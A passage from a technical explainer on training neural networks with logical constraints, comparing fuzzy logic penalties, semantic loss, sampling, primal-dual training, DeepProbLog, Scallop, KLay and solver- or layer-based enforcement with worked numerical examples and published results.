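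van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked through the derivatives of these and many other operators. The differences matter most when a constraint applies to many objects. In a sentence with ten phrases, "for every pair" joins 90 conditions with "and". Suppose each has a truth value of 0.95. Their product is about 0.01, and longer products can become too small for the computer to represent. Taking the logarithm solves this by turning the product into a sum, in which the worst conditions receive the largest corrections. Łukasiewicz logic gives exactly 0 and no gradient at all, since 90 conditions produce a signal only if their average truth exceeds 89/90, or about 0.989. van Krieken and colleagues prove that with n conditions the signal exists on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, which is already less than one in three million for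 ten. Gödel logic corrects the single worst pair and learns nothing from the other 89. If that pair is a genuine exception to the rule, the correction makes the network worse.

Averages avoid some of these problems. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes a system for training networks on fuzzy formulas, analyses generalised means, a family of averages that can give extra weight to high or low values. However, one factor in their derivative can grow without limit as all the inputs approach 0, which makes training unstable. *sLTN* (2026), a later variant of the system, lists the same three failures (a signal for only one input, no signal, an exploding signal) and still needs a numerical correction near 0 and 1.

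Product logic also has a weakness in theory. The derivative of a·b with respect to a is b, so when both conditions are nearly false, and most need correcting, each gets only a small gradient. Product logic still did best in experiments. Van Krieken and colleagues labelled 1% of the MNIST training images and used rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit" to learn from the rest. Accuracy was 95.2% without the rules, 96.5% with product logic, 95.3% with Gödel logic and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz logic. They gave the product penalty ten times the weight of the others, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

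Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also found product logic the most accurate (91.7%) when training on sums of two digits, but there Łukasiewicz logic (87.5%) did better than Gödel logic (82.9%). Computing the product through logarithms gave 90.5%. The two versions of the product are mathematically the same function, so gaps of about a point probably mean little, but the gap to Gödel logic is much larger. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the product's weakness rarely showed because the rules were short and the training signal was rich. It may well matter more with long rules.

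### Sampling

Computing semantic loss directly means adding up the probabilities of every combination of labels that satisfies the constraint, and n yes-or-no labels have 2ⁿ combinations. A route through a 4-by-4 grid can use any of 24 edges, so there are about 16.8 million combinations to check. Circuits can often shorten the exact calculation, but only if the software can exploit the constraint's logical structure. Pylon can instead estimate the loss by sampling.

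For each input, the software draws N labellings y₁, …, y_N at random from the network's outputs. It runs the developer's constraint function C on each one, which returns 1 if the labelling is admissible and 0 if it isn't. It then estimates the gradient of the loss as

∇L ≈ − Σⱼ C(yⱼ) · ∇log p(yⱼ) / Σⱼ C(yⱼ)

where p(yⱼ) is the probability that the network gives to labelling yⱼ. This is the REINFORCE estimator, borrowed from reinforcement learning. It needs the gradient of the network's own probabilities but never that of C, which is why Ahmed and colleagues can let C query a database. In the running example, about 49 of 100 draws pass. In about 20 of them works_for is false, and in about 29 all three labels are true. Training makes those labellings more probable, and with enough draws this produces the same pushes as the exact loss.

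The method works poorly when admissible labellings are rare. If each draw from the network satisfies the constraint with probability 0.001, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 draws will pass, leaving the software with nothing to reinforce. This is most likely early in training and with complicated constraints, which are also the ones that make sampling attractive.

For the version in DomiKnowS, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023), in *GLUECons*, divide the total probability of the sampled labellings that pass by the total probability of all the sampled labellings:

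R = Σ p(y), over sampled y that satisfy C / Σ p(y), over all sampled y

If each distinct labelling counts once, R reaches exactly 0.488 in the running example when all eight combinations have been sampled. The paper gives R as the loss, but R rises as satisfaction improves, so a program that minimises its loss has to use something like −log R, as Pylon does. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues found that sampling took more computation in training than the primal-dual method, because the software has to produce and test every sample.

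### Primal-dual training

Each of these penalties needs a weight. If the weight is too small, the constraint has little effect on the network, and if it is too large, the network satisfies the constraint but does poorly on its actual task. A program with 20 constraints may need 20 different weights, and finding them by trial and error is slow.

Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, let training find the weights. They first turn each constraint on labels into a soft-logic constraint on the network's probabilities. Let Vₖ be the amount by which the outputs violate constraint k, for instance one minus its fuzzy truth value. Each constraint has its own weight λₖ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and training looks for

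min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ) + Σₖ λₖ Vₖ(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for its ordinary loss. In its basic form the algorithm alternates two steps:

1. θ ← θ − η · ∇[ L(θ) + Σₖ λₖ Vₖ(θ) ]
2. λₖ ← λₖ + β · Vₖ(θ)

The first step improves the network under the current multipliers, and the second raises the multiplier of every constraint that the network still violates. The constants η and β set the step sizes. With Łukasiewicz logic, the running example has V = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If β is 0.1, the multiplier grows by 0.05 at every update while V stays at 0.5, so the penalty for a persistent violation keeps increasing.

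In this version the multiplier never shrinks, because V is never negative. Each declared constraint also has only one multiplier, which all pairs of phrases share. Suppose V is an average over the 90 pairs in a sentence, and one pair has a violation of 0.5 while the others have none. V is then less than 0.006, and the multiplier hardly changes. Primal-dual training is good at balancing constraints against one another, but it can easily leave a rare violation uncorrected when the constraint usually holds.

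### Inference-masked loss

Guo and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2020 with inference-masked loss. If a solver will enforce the constraints at prediction time anyway, the network needn't learn what the solver can work out. During training, the software runs the solver on the network's outputs and compares the result with the true labels. In its simplest form the loss is

L = − Σᵢ mᵢ · log pᵢ(yᵢ)

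where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the true label yᵢ. The mask mᵢ is 0 if the solver has recovered that label and 1 if it hasn't.

For the outputs 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the most probable admissible combination makes all three labels true, with probability 0.288. These labels are correct for the sentence about Washington, so all three masks are 0 and the network receives no correction, even though its output for organisation is wrongly below 0.5. If that output were 0.1, the solver would set works_for and organisation to false, because that combination has probability 0.162, compared with 0.072 for keeping all three labels true. Both changed labels would be wrong, and the loss would be −ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.53.

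This method needs true labels and has no penalty for violating the constraint. By design, it can leave the network's outputs inconsistent with the constraint. Only the solver enforces the constraint, so nothing does if a developer removes the solver after training to save time.

### Why a low loss does not exclude a violation

For a single input, a low semantic loss guarantees an admissible prediction only within an exact limit.

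A developer can write any constraint on yes-or-no labels as a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a label or its negation. The employment constraint has two clauses, "not works_for, or person" and "not works_for, or organisation". Thresholding breaks a clause only by making every literal in it false. With a threshold of 0.5, each of those literals is false with probability at least 0.5. If the outputs are independent and the k literals concern different labels, these probabilities multiply, so the clause is false with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. The constraint's satisfaction probability S is then at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so only a higher S guarantees that the thresholded labels satisfy the clause.

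| Literals in the longest clause | S must exceed | Loss must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.032 |
| 15 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

Below these levels, a lower loss doesn't mean that a prediction is more likely to be admissible. For example, outputs of 0.51 for works_for, 1 for person and 0.49 for organisation give an S of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30, yet the prediction is inadmissible because thresholding accepts works_for and rejects organisation. With outputs of 0.49, 0.6 and 0.6, the loss is higher, at 0.38, but the prediction is admissible because thresholding rejects works_for.

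The problem is much worse for long clauses. Suppose a constraint requires at least one of 15 labels, and the network gives each a probability of 0.3. Sampling the labels independently would almost certainly include at least one, so S is 0.995 and the loss is under 0.005. But thresholding rejects all 15 labels, which violates the constraint.

Developers usually monitor the average loss. The semantic-loss example that Manhaeve and colleagues give for DeepLog, for instance, averages it over a batch of inputs. If the longest clause has two literals, each input that violates the constraint has a loss of at least 0.288, so when the average is 0.01, at most 3.5% of the inputs can violate it. If the longest clause has 15 literals, every input could violate the constraint at the same average.

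Fuzzy penalties behave differently, and Łukasiewicz logic can give a violation a penalty of exactly zero. Suppose a network gives "traffic light" 0.9 and each of the three colours 0.35. For PiShield's requirement that a traffic light has a colour, the Łukasiewicz "or" adds 0.1 for "not a traffic light" to three times 0.35 and caps the total of 1.15 at 1. The requirement counts as completely true, so the penalty is zero, but thresholding returns a traffic light without a colour. Gödel logic avoids this problem because thresholding before or after taking minimums and maximums gives the same answer. Leaving aside values of exactly 0.5, the thresholded labels satisfy the constraint if its Gödel value is above 0.5 and violate it if the value is below 0.5. Gödel logic is therefore the most reliable of the three for checking a prediction, although it trained worst on the digit sums of Takemura and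 Inoue.

Training also may not bring the penalty near these limits. The optimiser lowers the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty, so it can leave a violation in place if removing it would raise the total. After Xu and colleagues trained a network with semantic loss to find routes through a grid, about 30% of its test outputs were still not valid paths. The bound also applies only to inputs on which the loss was computed, so even a negligible training loss does not guarantee that the constraint holds for new sentences. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues accordingly state that training-time methods cannot guarantee consistent outputs without some further operation at prediction time.

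### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

Even when training removes the violations, the network may have learned nothing about organisations, because it can satisfy the employment constraint just by predicting works_for less often.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this problem in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the MNIST training set and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 after a rotation of 180 degrees, the original image is a 6. The rule gives the network enough information to identify sixes, because it can learn nines from labelled examples. The last two columns below refer to sixes in the test set.

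| Training method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Image recognised as a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Primal-dual, better of two versions | 89.3% | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| DL2, another logic-based penalty | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Semantic loss raised satisfaction of the rule from 27% to 97% because the network learned not to label a rotated 6 as a 9. The network did not learn to recognise any 6s, and the rule lowered overall accuracy by about four points.

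The gradients show why this route is easy. Let a be the probability of the premise and c that of the conclusion. With sigmoid outputs, semantic loss pushes the premise's score down and the conclusion's score up, and the push on the premise is (1 − a)/c times as strong as the push on the conclusion. The premise therefore gets the stronger push whenever 1 − a is greater than c. A network trained without labelled sixes might give the conclusion a probability of 0.01. If it gives the premise 0.9, the push on the premise is ten times as strong. Every step that lowers a increases this ratio.

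The data add a further imbalance, because perhaps only one pair in a sentence with 90 pairs is a real case of employment. Suppose that for each of the other 89 the network gives works_for 0.05 and the conclusion 0.1. These pairs satisfy the constraint with a probability of about 0.96, yet semantic loss still pushes each works_for score down by about 0.045. All 89 pushes act on the bias, a constant that the classifier adds to every works_for score, and they add up to about 4. The one real case adds another push in the same direction if its outputs are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. Employment labels would counteract this, but unlabelled sentences have none.

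van Krieken and colleagues compare this with an old puzzle about the sentence "all ravens are black". Most things are neither ravens nor black, so when a network reports a non-black raven, the safest correction is usually that the object was no raven. In their digit experiment with product logic, only 8% of the total gradient went to the conclusions of the rules. The obvious alternative is worse. One Gödel form of "if" never lowers the premise and always raises the conclusion, and only 11% of its corrections were right, about as many as random corrections would get. They propose reshaping the implication so that cases which already satisfy the rule produce little gradient, which reduces the pressure from all those non-ravens.

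Li and colleagues instead make the training keep track of how it satisfies each rule. They rewrite the digit rule as a clause, "the rotated image is not a 9, or the original is a 6". Each half has a cost, S₁ or S₂, which is zero when that half holds. The cost of the clause is

min over τ between 0 and 1 of τ·S₁ + (1 − τ)·S₂

For "and", the minimum becomes a maximum. Training adjusts τ in small steps alongside the network's weights, so both halves receive part of the correction until τ settles at 0 or 1. A second technique divides the squared penalty by its recent average size, so the penalty weight doesn't have to be chosen by hand. As violations shrink, the remaining ones count for more.

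The method also helped on other tasks. With labels for 2% of a set of handwritten formulas, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.1%, compared with 62.9% for DL2. When predicting shortest distances in a graph, it reduced the mean squared error from 8.90 to 7.09, while DL2 increased it to 14.21.

It is less clear why the method avoids the easy route. Nothing in the formula favours the conclusion over the negated premise. Once τ has settled, the clause's penalty is the smaller of their two penalties, much as in Gödel logic, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds before then. On the digit task, the labelled nines probably help, because the loss rises if the network stops recognising nine-shaped images.

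A success that depends on the path of training may not survive a change of set-up, and this one didn't in a 2026 retest. Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data, averaging over ten runs. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog again recognised none of the sixes. The method of Li and colleagues also recognised none, though the original paper had reported 97.7%. Takemura and Inoue don't explain the difference. A shorter or differently tuned training run is a plausible cause, and they were also promoting their own method. Even so, a remedy that can drop from 98% to zero needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

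Their own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix and uses the Łukasiewicz version of "and", recognised 92.3% of the sixes. They attribute this to its direct link between each network output and one logical statement but acknowledge that NeurASP has such a link too and recognised none. DeepStochLog, an older system that builds its rules from probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When they hid the nines instead of the sixes, their method recognised only 65.6% of the nines, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

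Neither paper offers a penalty that reliably avoids the problem, but both show how to detect it by reporting how often the conclusion holds separately from how often the premise fails. For the employment constraint, this means counting how often the network recognises the employer as an organisation in sentences that actually describe employment.

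## What changes when the network's answer is computed through the rules?

A penalty affects only training, so the trained network must still produce every answer itself. DeepProbLog and Scallop keep the rules in the model. The network identifies basic facts, such as which digit an image shows, and a logic program computes the answer from them during both training and prediction. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced neural predicates for this purpose in *DeepProbLog* (2018) and described the algorithm more fully in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019).

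### From a query to a gradient

Suppose a training example for the digit-sum program consists of two images and the label 1. DeepProbLog processes it as follows.

1. **Grounding.** The software starts from the query "the sum is 1" and works backwards to the cases of the rule that could prove it. There are only two, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so it ignores the digits from 2 to 9. Listing every combination of two digits and a sum would give 1,900 cases.
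2. **Collecting the proofs.** It joins the two proofs into one formula: the first image shows 0 and the second shows 1, or the first shows 1 and the second shows 0.
3. **Compilation.** It turns the formula into a circuit, in which each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition.
4. **Inserting probabilities.** Suppose the network gives the first image 0.7 for 0 and 0.3 for 1, and the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. These numbers go into the circuit's inputs.
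5. **Evaluation.** The circuit computes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, the probability that the sum is 1.
6. **Gradients.** The loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.478. Each node of the circuit carries its derivatives along with its value, adding them at an addition and applying the product rule at a multiplication. The results pass to the network, where ordinary training takes over.

| | Network's probability | Derivative of P(sum = 1) | Probability if the sum is 1 | Push on the score |
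|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image shows 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| First image shows 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Second image shows 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second image shows 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The loss is the same as semantic loss for the formula "the two digits add up to 1".

### Learning digits from their sums

This is distant supervision, since the individual images are unlabelled. In the example, training strengthens the reading "0 and then 1" because the network already gives it a higher probability. If the images show 1 and then 0, the update makes the network worse at reading both, even though it raises the probability of the correct sum.

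Other examples have to correct such mistakes. A sum of 0 has only one proof, so it identifies both images as zeros, and a sum of 18 likewise identifies both as nines. Once the network recognises zeros, finding a clear zero in a pair that sums to 1 identifies the other image as a one. If the data contained only pairs with sum 1, a network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would get every sum right, so training would not correct it.

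If a clear 0 and a clear 1 are wrongly labeled with the sum 7, the network can lower the loss only by misreading the images. Manhaeve and colleagues add a noise probability to the program, which allows a label to be a random number between 0 and 18 instead of the actual sum. Training estimates the share of noisy labels along with the network's weights, so it can treat a bad label as noise rather than as evidence about the digits.

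### What the rule binds

Derkinderen and colleagues used the same software to compare both uses of the rule on the task of adding two numbers of one to four digits each. In one version the rule computed the sum, and in the other the network predicted the sum directly and the rule only added a penalty. The figures are median accuracies in per cent over ten runs.

| | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
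|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule computes the sum | 97.90 | 95.64 | 94.21 | 91.76 |
| Rule only adds a penalty | 97.26 | 83.66 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| No rule | 97.46 | 79.36 | 1.02 | 0.00 |

The penalty's weight was not tuned, and tuning might improve the result somewhat. But it is unlikely to close the gap at four digits, where there are 19,999 possible sums. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and using each once gives only 7,500 pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network that predicts the sum directly is never trained on most of the possible sums. With the rule in the model, the network only has to tell ten digits apart. This advantage requires a rule that defines the answer completely.

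The remaining errors come from reading the images. A correct four-digit sum normally requires eight correct digits, so 91.76% accuracy on the sums corresponds to about 98.9% per image. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) likewise reports that most failures of its programs came from the neural part. In a task about family relations, for example, the language model correctly extracted only 84.69% of the stated relations. The rules derive the right conclusion from the facts they receive, but they don't ensure that those facts are correct.

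Derkinderen and colleagues describe the guarantee as hard, given the network's predictions. It holds for the probabilities but can fail when software converts them into definite labels. Suppose the networks in the alarm example give burglary and earthquake a probability of 0.4 each. Under the rule, the probability of an alarm is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports an alarm but neither a burglary nor an earthquake, which violates the rule even though every calculation was exact.

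The same can happen with sums. If each of two images has probability 0.55 of showing 0 and 0.45 of showing 1, the most probable sum is 1, with probability 0.495, although each image is more likely to show 0. A developer can prevent this by decoding the digits first and then adding them, so that the system returns 0, 0 and a sum of 0. The three labels then always agree, but if the network's probabilities are accurate, that sum is right only 30% of the time. A developer whose application displays the symbols next to the answer therefore has to choose between the most probable answer and one that matches the displayed symbols.

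### Why exact inference is expensive

Adding up the probabilities of the proofs works for digit sums because two proofs can never be true together. Manhaeve and colleagues also give an example in which they can. An earthquake has probability 0.2, a burglary 0.1, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. Mary calls if she hears the alarm and either event has set it off. The proof through the earthquake has probability 0.10 and the proof through the burglary 0.05. Their sum, 0.15, is too high because it double-counts the case in which both events happen. The correct probability is 0.14.

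Compilation removes the overlap by rewriting "earthquake or burglary" as "earthquake, or burglary without an earthquake". The circuit then computes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14. In general, the branches of every "or" in the compiled formula must exclude each other, and the branches of every "and" must have no variables in common. Evaluating the circuit then gives the exact probability through additions and multiplications, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

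Finding such a form is the hard part. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) state that the conversion is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. When every fact has probability ½, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n facts is equally likely, so multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of combinations that satisfy it. A method that always computed the probability quickly would therefore also count the solutions quickly, and nobody knows a fast counting method that works for every formula.

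A circuit is reusable because its shape doesn't depend on the network's outputs. Every pair of images with the label 1 can use the same circuit, so training can compile it once and reuse it for thousands of examples. Reuse saves less compilation work when each input needs its own formula. For instance, a program that works out who outranks whom derives different proofs for documents that mention different people.

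### Keeping only the best proofs

Scallop reduces the cost by approximating. It attaches a tag to each fact and combines the tags as the rules run, and the developer chooses the type of tag. The simplest tags are single numbers. For more accuracy, a tag can hold a list of proofs, from which Scallop discards all but the k most probable at every step before computing the probability of those that remain. Applied to the two examples, the main options give:

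| Method | P(sum = 1) | P(Mary calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Product for "and", sum (at most 1) for "or" | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Best proof only (k = 1) | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Best three proofs (k = 3) | 0.62 | 0.14 |

With k = 1, Scallop keeps the proof 0 + 1 and drops 1 + 0, which lowers the computed probability by 0.06. The effect on training is larger. With the same loss as before, the push towards "the first image shows 0" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the push towards "the second image shows 1" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, because the discarded proof no longer counts against them. The network therefore settles sooner on whichever reading is more probable, which is riskiest early in training. A sum of 9 has ten proofs, and an untrained network gives each a probability of about 0.01, so a nearly random difference determines which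 proof training reinforces.

Dropping proofs makes a conclusion look less probable than it is, but it can make the conclusion's negation look more probable. The exact probability that nothing has set off the alarm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only the earthquake as a possible cause, so it computes this probability as 0.8. A program that acts when there is no alarm would therefore rely on too high a probability, which matters more if many causes are dropped.

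A small k often works well in practice. Li and colleagues used k = 1 for a simplified Pac-Man game, in which a network recognises the objects in a maze and rules find a path that avoids the enemies. The program succeeded in 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while a purely neural player reached 84.9% after 50,000. The neural player also had to learn the game's rules, which a person had written into the Scallop program, but the result shows that a network can learn from a single proof at a time. Li and colleagues recommend k = 3 as the usual compromise.

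They also measured how training time, in seconds per pass through the training data, grows when the task is to add two, three or four single digits.

| Digits added | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 185 | 21,430 |
| 3 | 71 | 1,430 | 30,898 |
| 4 | 77 | 4,329 | timed out |

The time hardly changes with k = 3, because the lists of proofs stay short however many proofs exist, but it rises steeply with k = 10. A large enough k would make the computation exact, but it would again take the full time.

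The comparison with DeepProbLog is much less certain. For two digits, Scallop with k = 3 was about 300 times as fast in this experiment. On the same task, Maene and colleagues found Scallop only about five times as fast, taking 52 seconds against DeepProbLog's 242. For two-digit numbers, they found it slower, at 601 seconds against 323. Differences in hardware and software versions probably explain part of the disagreement. The measurements support the claim that a small k limits growth, but they don't establish that Scallop is generally faster than exact inference.

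### Faster circuits

Exact systems were also slow because their software usually evaluated a circuit one node at a time. Running this method on a graphics processor could even make it slower, since graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

KLay, a system by Maene and colleagues, arranges the circuit in layers. For the two images above, the first layer multiplies the input probabilities to get 0.14, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.24 for the four combinations of digits. The next layer adds the probabilities of combinations with the same sum, which gives 0.14 for a sum of 0, 0.62 for 1 and 0.24 for 2. All the operations in a layer run at the same time. KLay also merges identical parts of different circuits, so one combined circuit computes all 19 possible sums of two digits. It can also process many pairs of images together.

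None of this changes the result, so accuracy is unaffected. On a path-finding task with a circuit of 1.1 million nodes, KLay cut the time to evaluate the circuit and its gradient for 128 inputs from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the logic was no longer the slower part. When Maene and colleagues used KLay for DeepProbLog's single-digit sums, a pass through the training data took 1.3 seconds instead of 242.

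DeepLog uses KLay to run its circuits. Derkinderen and colleagues timed it on adding two numbers, and Manhaeve and colleagues reprinted the results in their 2026 paper on the released software. The times are in milliseconds per query and include the neural network.

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
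| 1 | 6.14 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.152 |
| 4 | no figure | 196 | 54.0 |

For two-digit numbers, DeepLog on a graphics processor is about 23,000 times as fast as DeepProbLog. Part of this gain comes from batching. DeepLog's time per query is the time for a large batch divided by the number of queries in it, while DeepProbLog handles one query at a time. A user who submits a single query will not see the same speed-up.

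Running time still grows as steeply as before. Each additional digit multiplies the number of digit combinations by 100, and on the graphics processor the time rises 100-fold from two digits to three and 355-fold from three to four. Four-digit sums on DeepLog take longer than two-digit sums on DeepProbLog, so DeepLog's enormous gain in speed makes up for less than two extra digits.

The timings also leave out compilation, which DeepLog does once in advance. Addition is an easy test of that step, because its proofs already exclude one another and the formula doesn't need rewriting. A problem with many overlapping proofs could fail at compilation, before KLay had a circuit to accelerate.

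Rewriting the rule can help far more than faster hardware. A program can add long numbers column by column, carrying a digit when necessary, instead of listing every pair of complete numbers. Derkinderen and colleagues found that this version took 5.2 milliseconds per batch for one-digit numbers and only 6.1 for ten-digit numbers. Accuracy on the ten-digit sums was 85%, about what one would expect if the network reads each of the 20 images correctly 99.2% of the time. Column addition works because each column affects the next only through the carry, and Derkinderen and colleagues caution that such a reduction is not possible in general.

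## How can a framework make a violating prediction impossible?

A rule can compute the sum of two digits, but the employment constraint can only check a network's predictions, so the outputs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 still need correcting. Hard enforcement adds a step after the network that can return only the five admissible combinations. A framework can search for the best of these combinations, correct the scores label by label, or remove the inadmissible combinations from the probability distribution. Each method guarantees an admissible prediction, but different methods may return different ones.

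### Searching with a solver

DomiKnowS searches by integer linear programming, as Roth and Yih did. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues write the problem as

maximise (log F)ᵀ y, subject to C(y) ≤ 0

where F contains the network's probabilities, y contains a 0 or 1 for each possible decision, and C expresses the constraints as inequalities. Both "yes" and "no" count as decisions here. If y covered only the "yes" decisions, every term would be negative, and the solver would do best by predicting nothing at all.

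Leaving out a constant, the program for the running example is

maximise 1.386·w + 2.197·p − 0.405·o

subject to v ≤ p, v ≤ o, v ≥ p + o − 1 and w ≤ v

where all four variables are 0 or 1. The coefficients are log-odds. For works_for, the coefficient is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. A label above 0.5 has a positive coefficient, so without the constraint the solver would return the same labels as a threshold of 0.5. Compared with those labels, making organisation true costs 0.405 and dropping works_for costs 1.386. The solver therefore makes organisation true.

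That is correct for "Washington is employed by Associated Press". But suppose the network gives the same numbers for "Washington flew to Seattle". Thresholding wrongly predicts works_for but correctly rejects Seattle as an organisation. The solver keeps the first error and adds a second by labelling Seattle an organisation. A checker could have flagged the thresholded labels because they contradict each other, but it would find no contradiction in the solver's labels.

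Further constraints can prevent this. Suppose the network also gives location(Seattle) 0.8, and the developer has declared that nothing is both a location and an organisation. Keeping works_for now means adding organisation and dropping location, for a total penalty of 0.405 + 1.386 = 1.791. The penalty for dropping works_for is still 1.386, so the solver drops it and gets everything right.

The solver also combines evidence from different pairs. If the network gives organisation(Associated Press) a probability of 0.3, accepting that label lowers the objective by 0.847. One person with a works_for probability of 0.6 raises it by 0.405, so the solver drops the employment claim. Three such people raise it by 1.216, which is enough for the solver to label Associated Press an organisation.

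Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues' results on news sentences show that the solver both adds and removes labels. With a quarter of the training data, it raised recall for entities from 0.762 to 0.816 and their F1 score from 0.818 to 0.847. Recall for relations fell from 0.807 to 0.770, and their F1 score fell from 0.872 to 0.860. With all the data, the F1 score for relations rose from 0.934 to 0.944, because precision rose by more than recall fell. On the WIQA questions about cause and effect, the solver alone raised accuracy from 74.22% to 79.05%, while the primal-dual penalty alone raised it to 76.59%. Most of the gain from combining the two therefore came from the solver.

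### Changing as few labels as possible

A repair can also start from the thresholded labels and change as few of them as possible. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) defines repair this way and computes it with a MaxSAT solver. The solver takes hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, of which it satisfies as many as it can. The constraint supplies the hard clauses, and the thresholded labels, here works_for, person and not organisation, are the soft clauses.

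The solver must violate one soft clause. It can add organisation or drop works_for, and since each is a single change, the definition doesn't favour either. The same tie would occur if works_for had a probability of 0.51 and organisation 0.01, although dropping works_for would clearly be the better guess. Counting changes makes sense if a developer has only the final labels from somebody else's system, but it wastes information if the probabilities are available.

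The difference lies in the objective, not the type of solver. If a developer weights each soft clause by the size of the label's log-odds, MaxSAT finds the same answer as the integer program. *Deep Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) instead bases the penalty for changing a label on its average precision, so labels the model usually predicts well are harder to change. This weight reflects that a network is generally poor at recognising organisations, but on its own it can't show that the network is unsure about this particular one.

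### Correcting the scores in a layer

CCN+ and PiShield use no solver at prediction time. They add a layer to the network that raises or lowers scores until they fit the rules. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, developed an earlier version, CCN(h), for rules that conclude that a label applies. The layer computes the new score of that label as

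new score = max(old score, lowest score among the rule's conditions)

For "if works_for then organisation", this raises the organisation score to max(0.4, 0.8) = 0.8. For "if works_for then person", the person score stays at max(0.9, 0.8) = 0.9. The works_for score remains 0.8. Since organisation now scores at least as high as works_for, no single threshold can accept works_for and reject organisation.

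Rules with negated conditions are guaranteed to hold only at a particular threshold. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give a medical example: if an image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part. The layer scores "not upper" as 1 minus the score for "upper". Suppose the network gives 0.9 for abdomen, 0.2 for middle, 0.4 for upper and 0.3 for lower. The lowest-scoring condition is "not upper", at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the layer raises "lower" to 0.6. The labels satisfy the rule at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 the system reports an abdomen without any of its parts, which violates the rule. A developer who needs a threshold of 0.7 must replace "1 minus the score" with a decreasing function that leaves 0.7 unchanged.

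CCN(h) only adds labels, and it requires rules in which no label depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules. Such rules give exactly one smallest set of labels to add, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of rules. Without this restriction, there may be no smallest set or several, and finding one can take exponential time.

*CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, extended the approach to all of propositional logic, so rules can also exclude labels. For instance, the rule "if red then not green" limits the score for green to at most 1 minus the score for red. According to Buleshnyi and colleagues, the software puts the labels in a fixed order, turns each clause into a rule about whichever of its labels comes last, and then corrects the labels one at a time in that order.

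The order can determine the repair. If works_for comes before organisation, the clause "not works_for, or organisation" becomes "if works_for then organisation", which raises organisation to 0.8. If organisation comes first, the same clause becomes "if not organisation then not works_for", which lowers works_for to 0.4. Here are the results for the running example and for a second sentence in which the network is almost sure that the employer is no organisation:

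| Method | Outputs 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | Outputs 0.51, 0.9, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable admissible combination | adds organisation | drops works_for |
| Fewest changed labels | either | either |
| Layer, works_for first | adds organisation | adds organisation |
| Layer, works_for last | drops works_for | drops works_for |

In the second sentence, a layer that starts with works_for raises organisation from 0.01 to 0.51 because of a relation that the network only barely predicted. Buleshnyi and colleagues put the labels that occur in the most clauses first in their experiments. In the running example, works_for would come first because it is the only label in both clauses.

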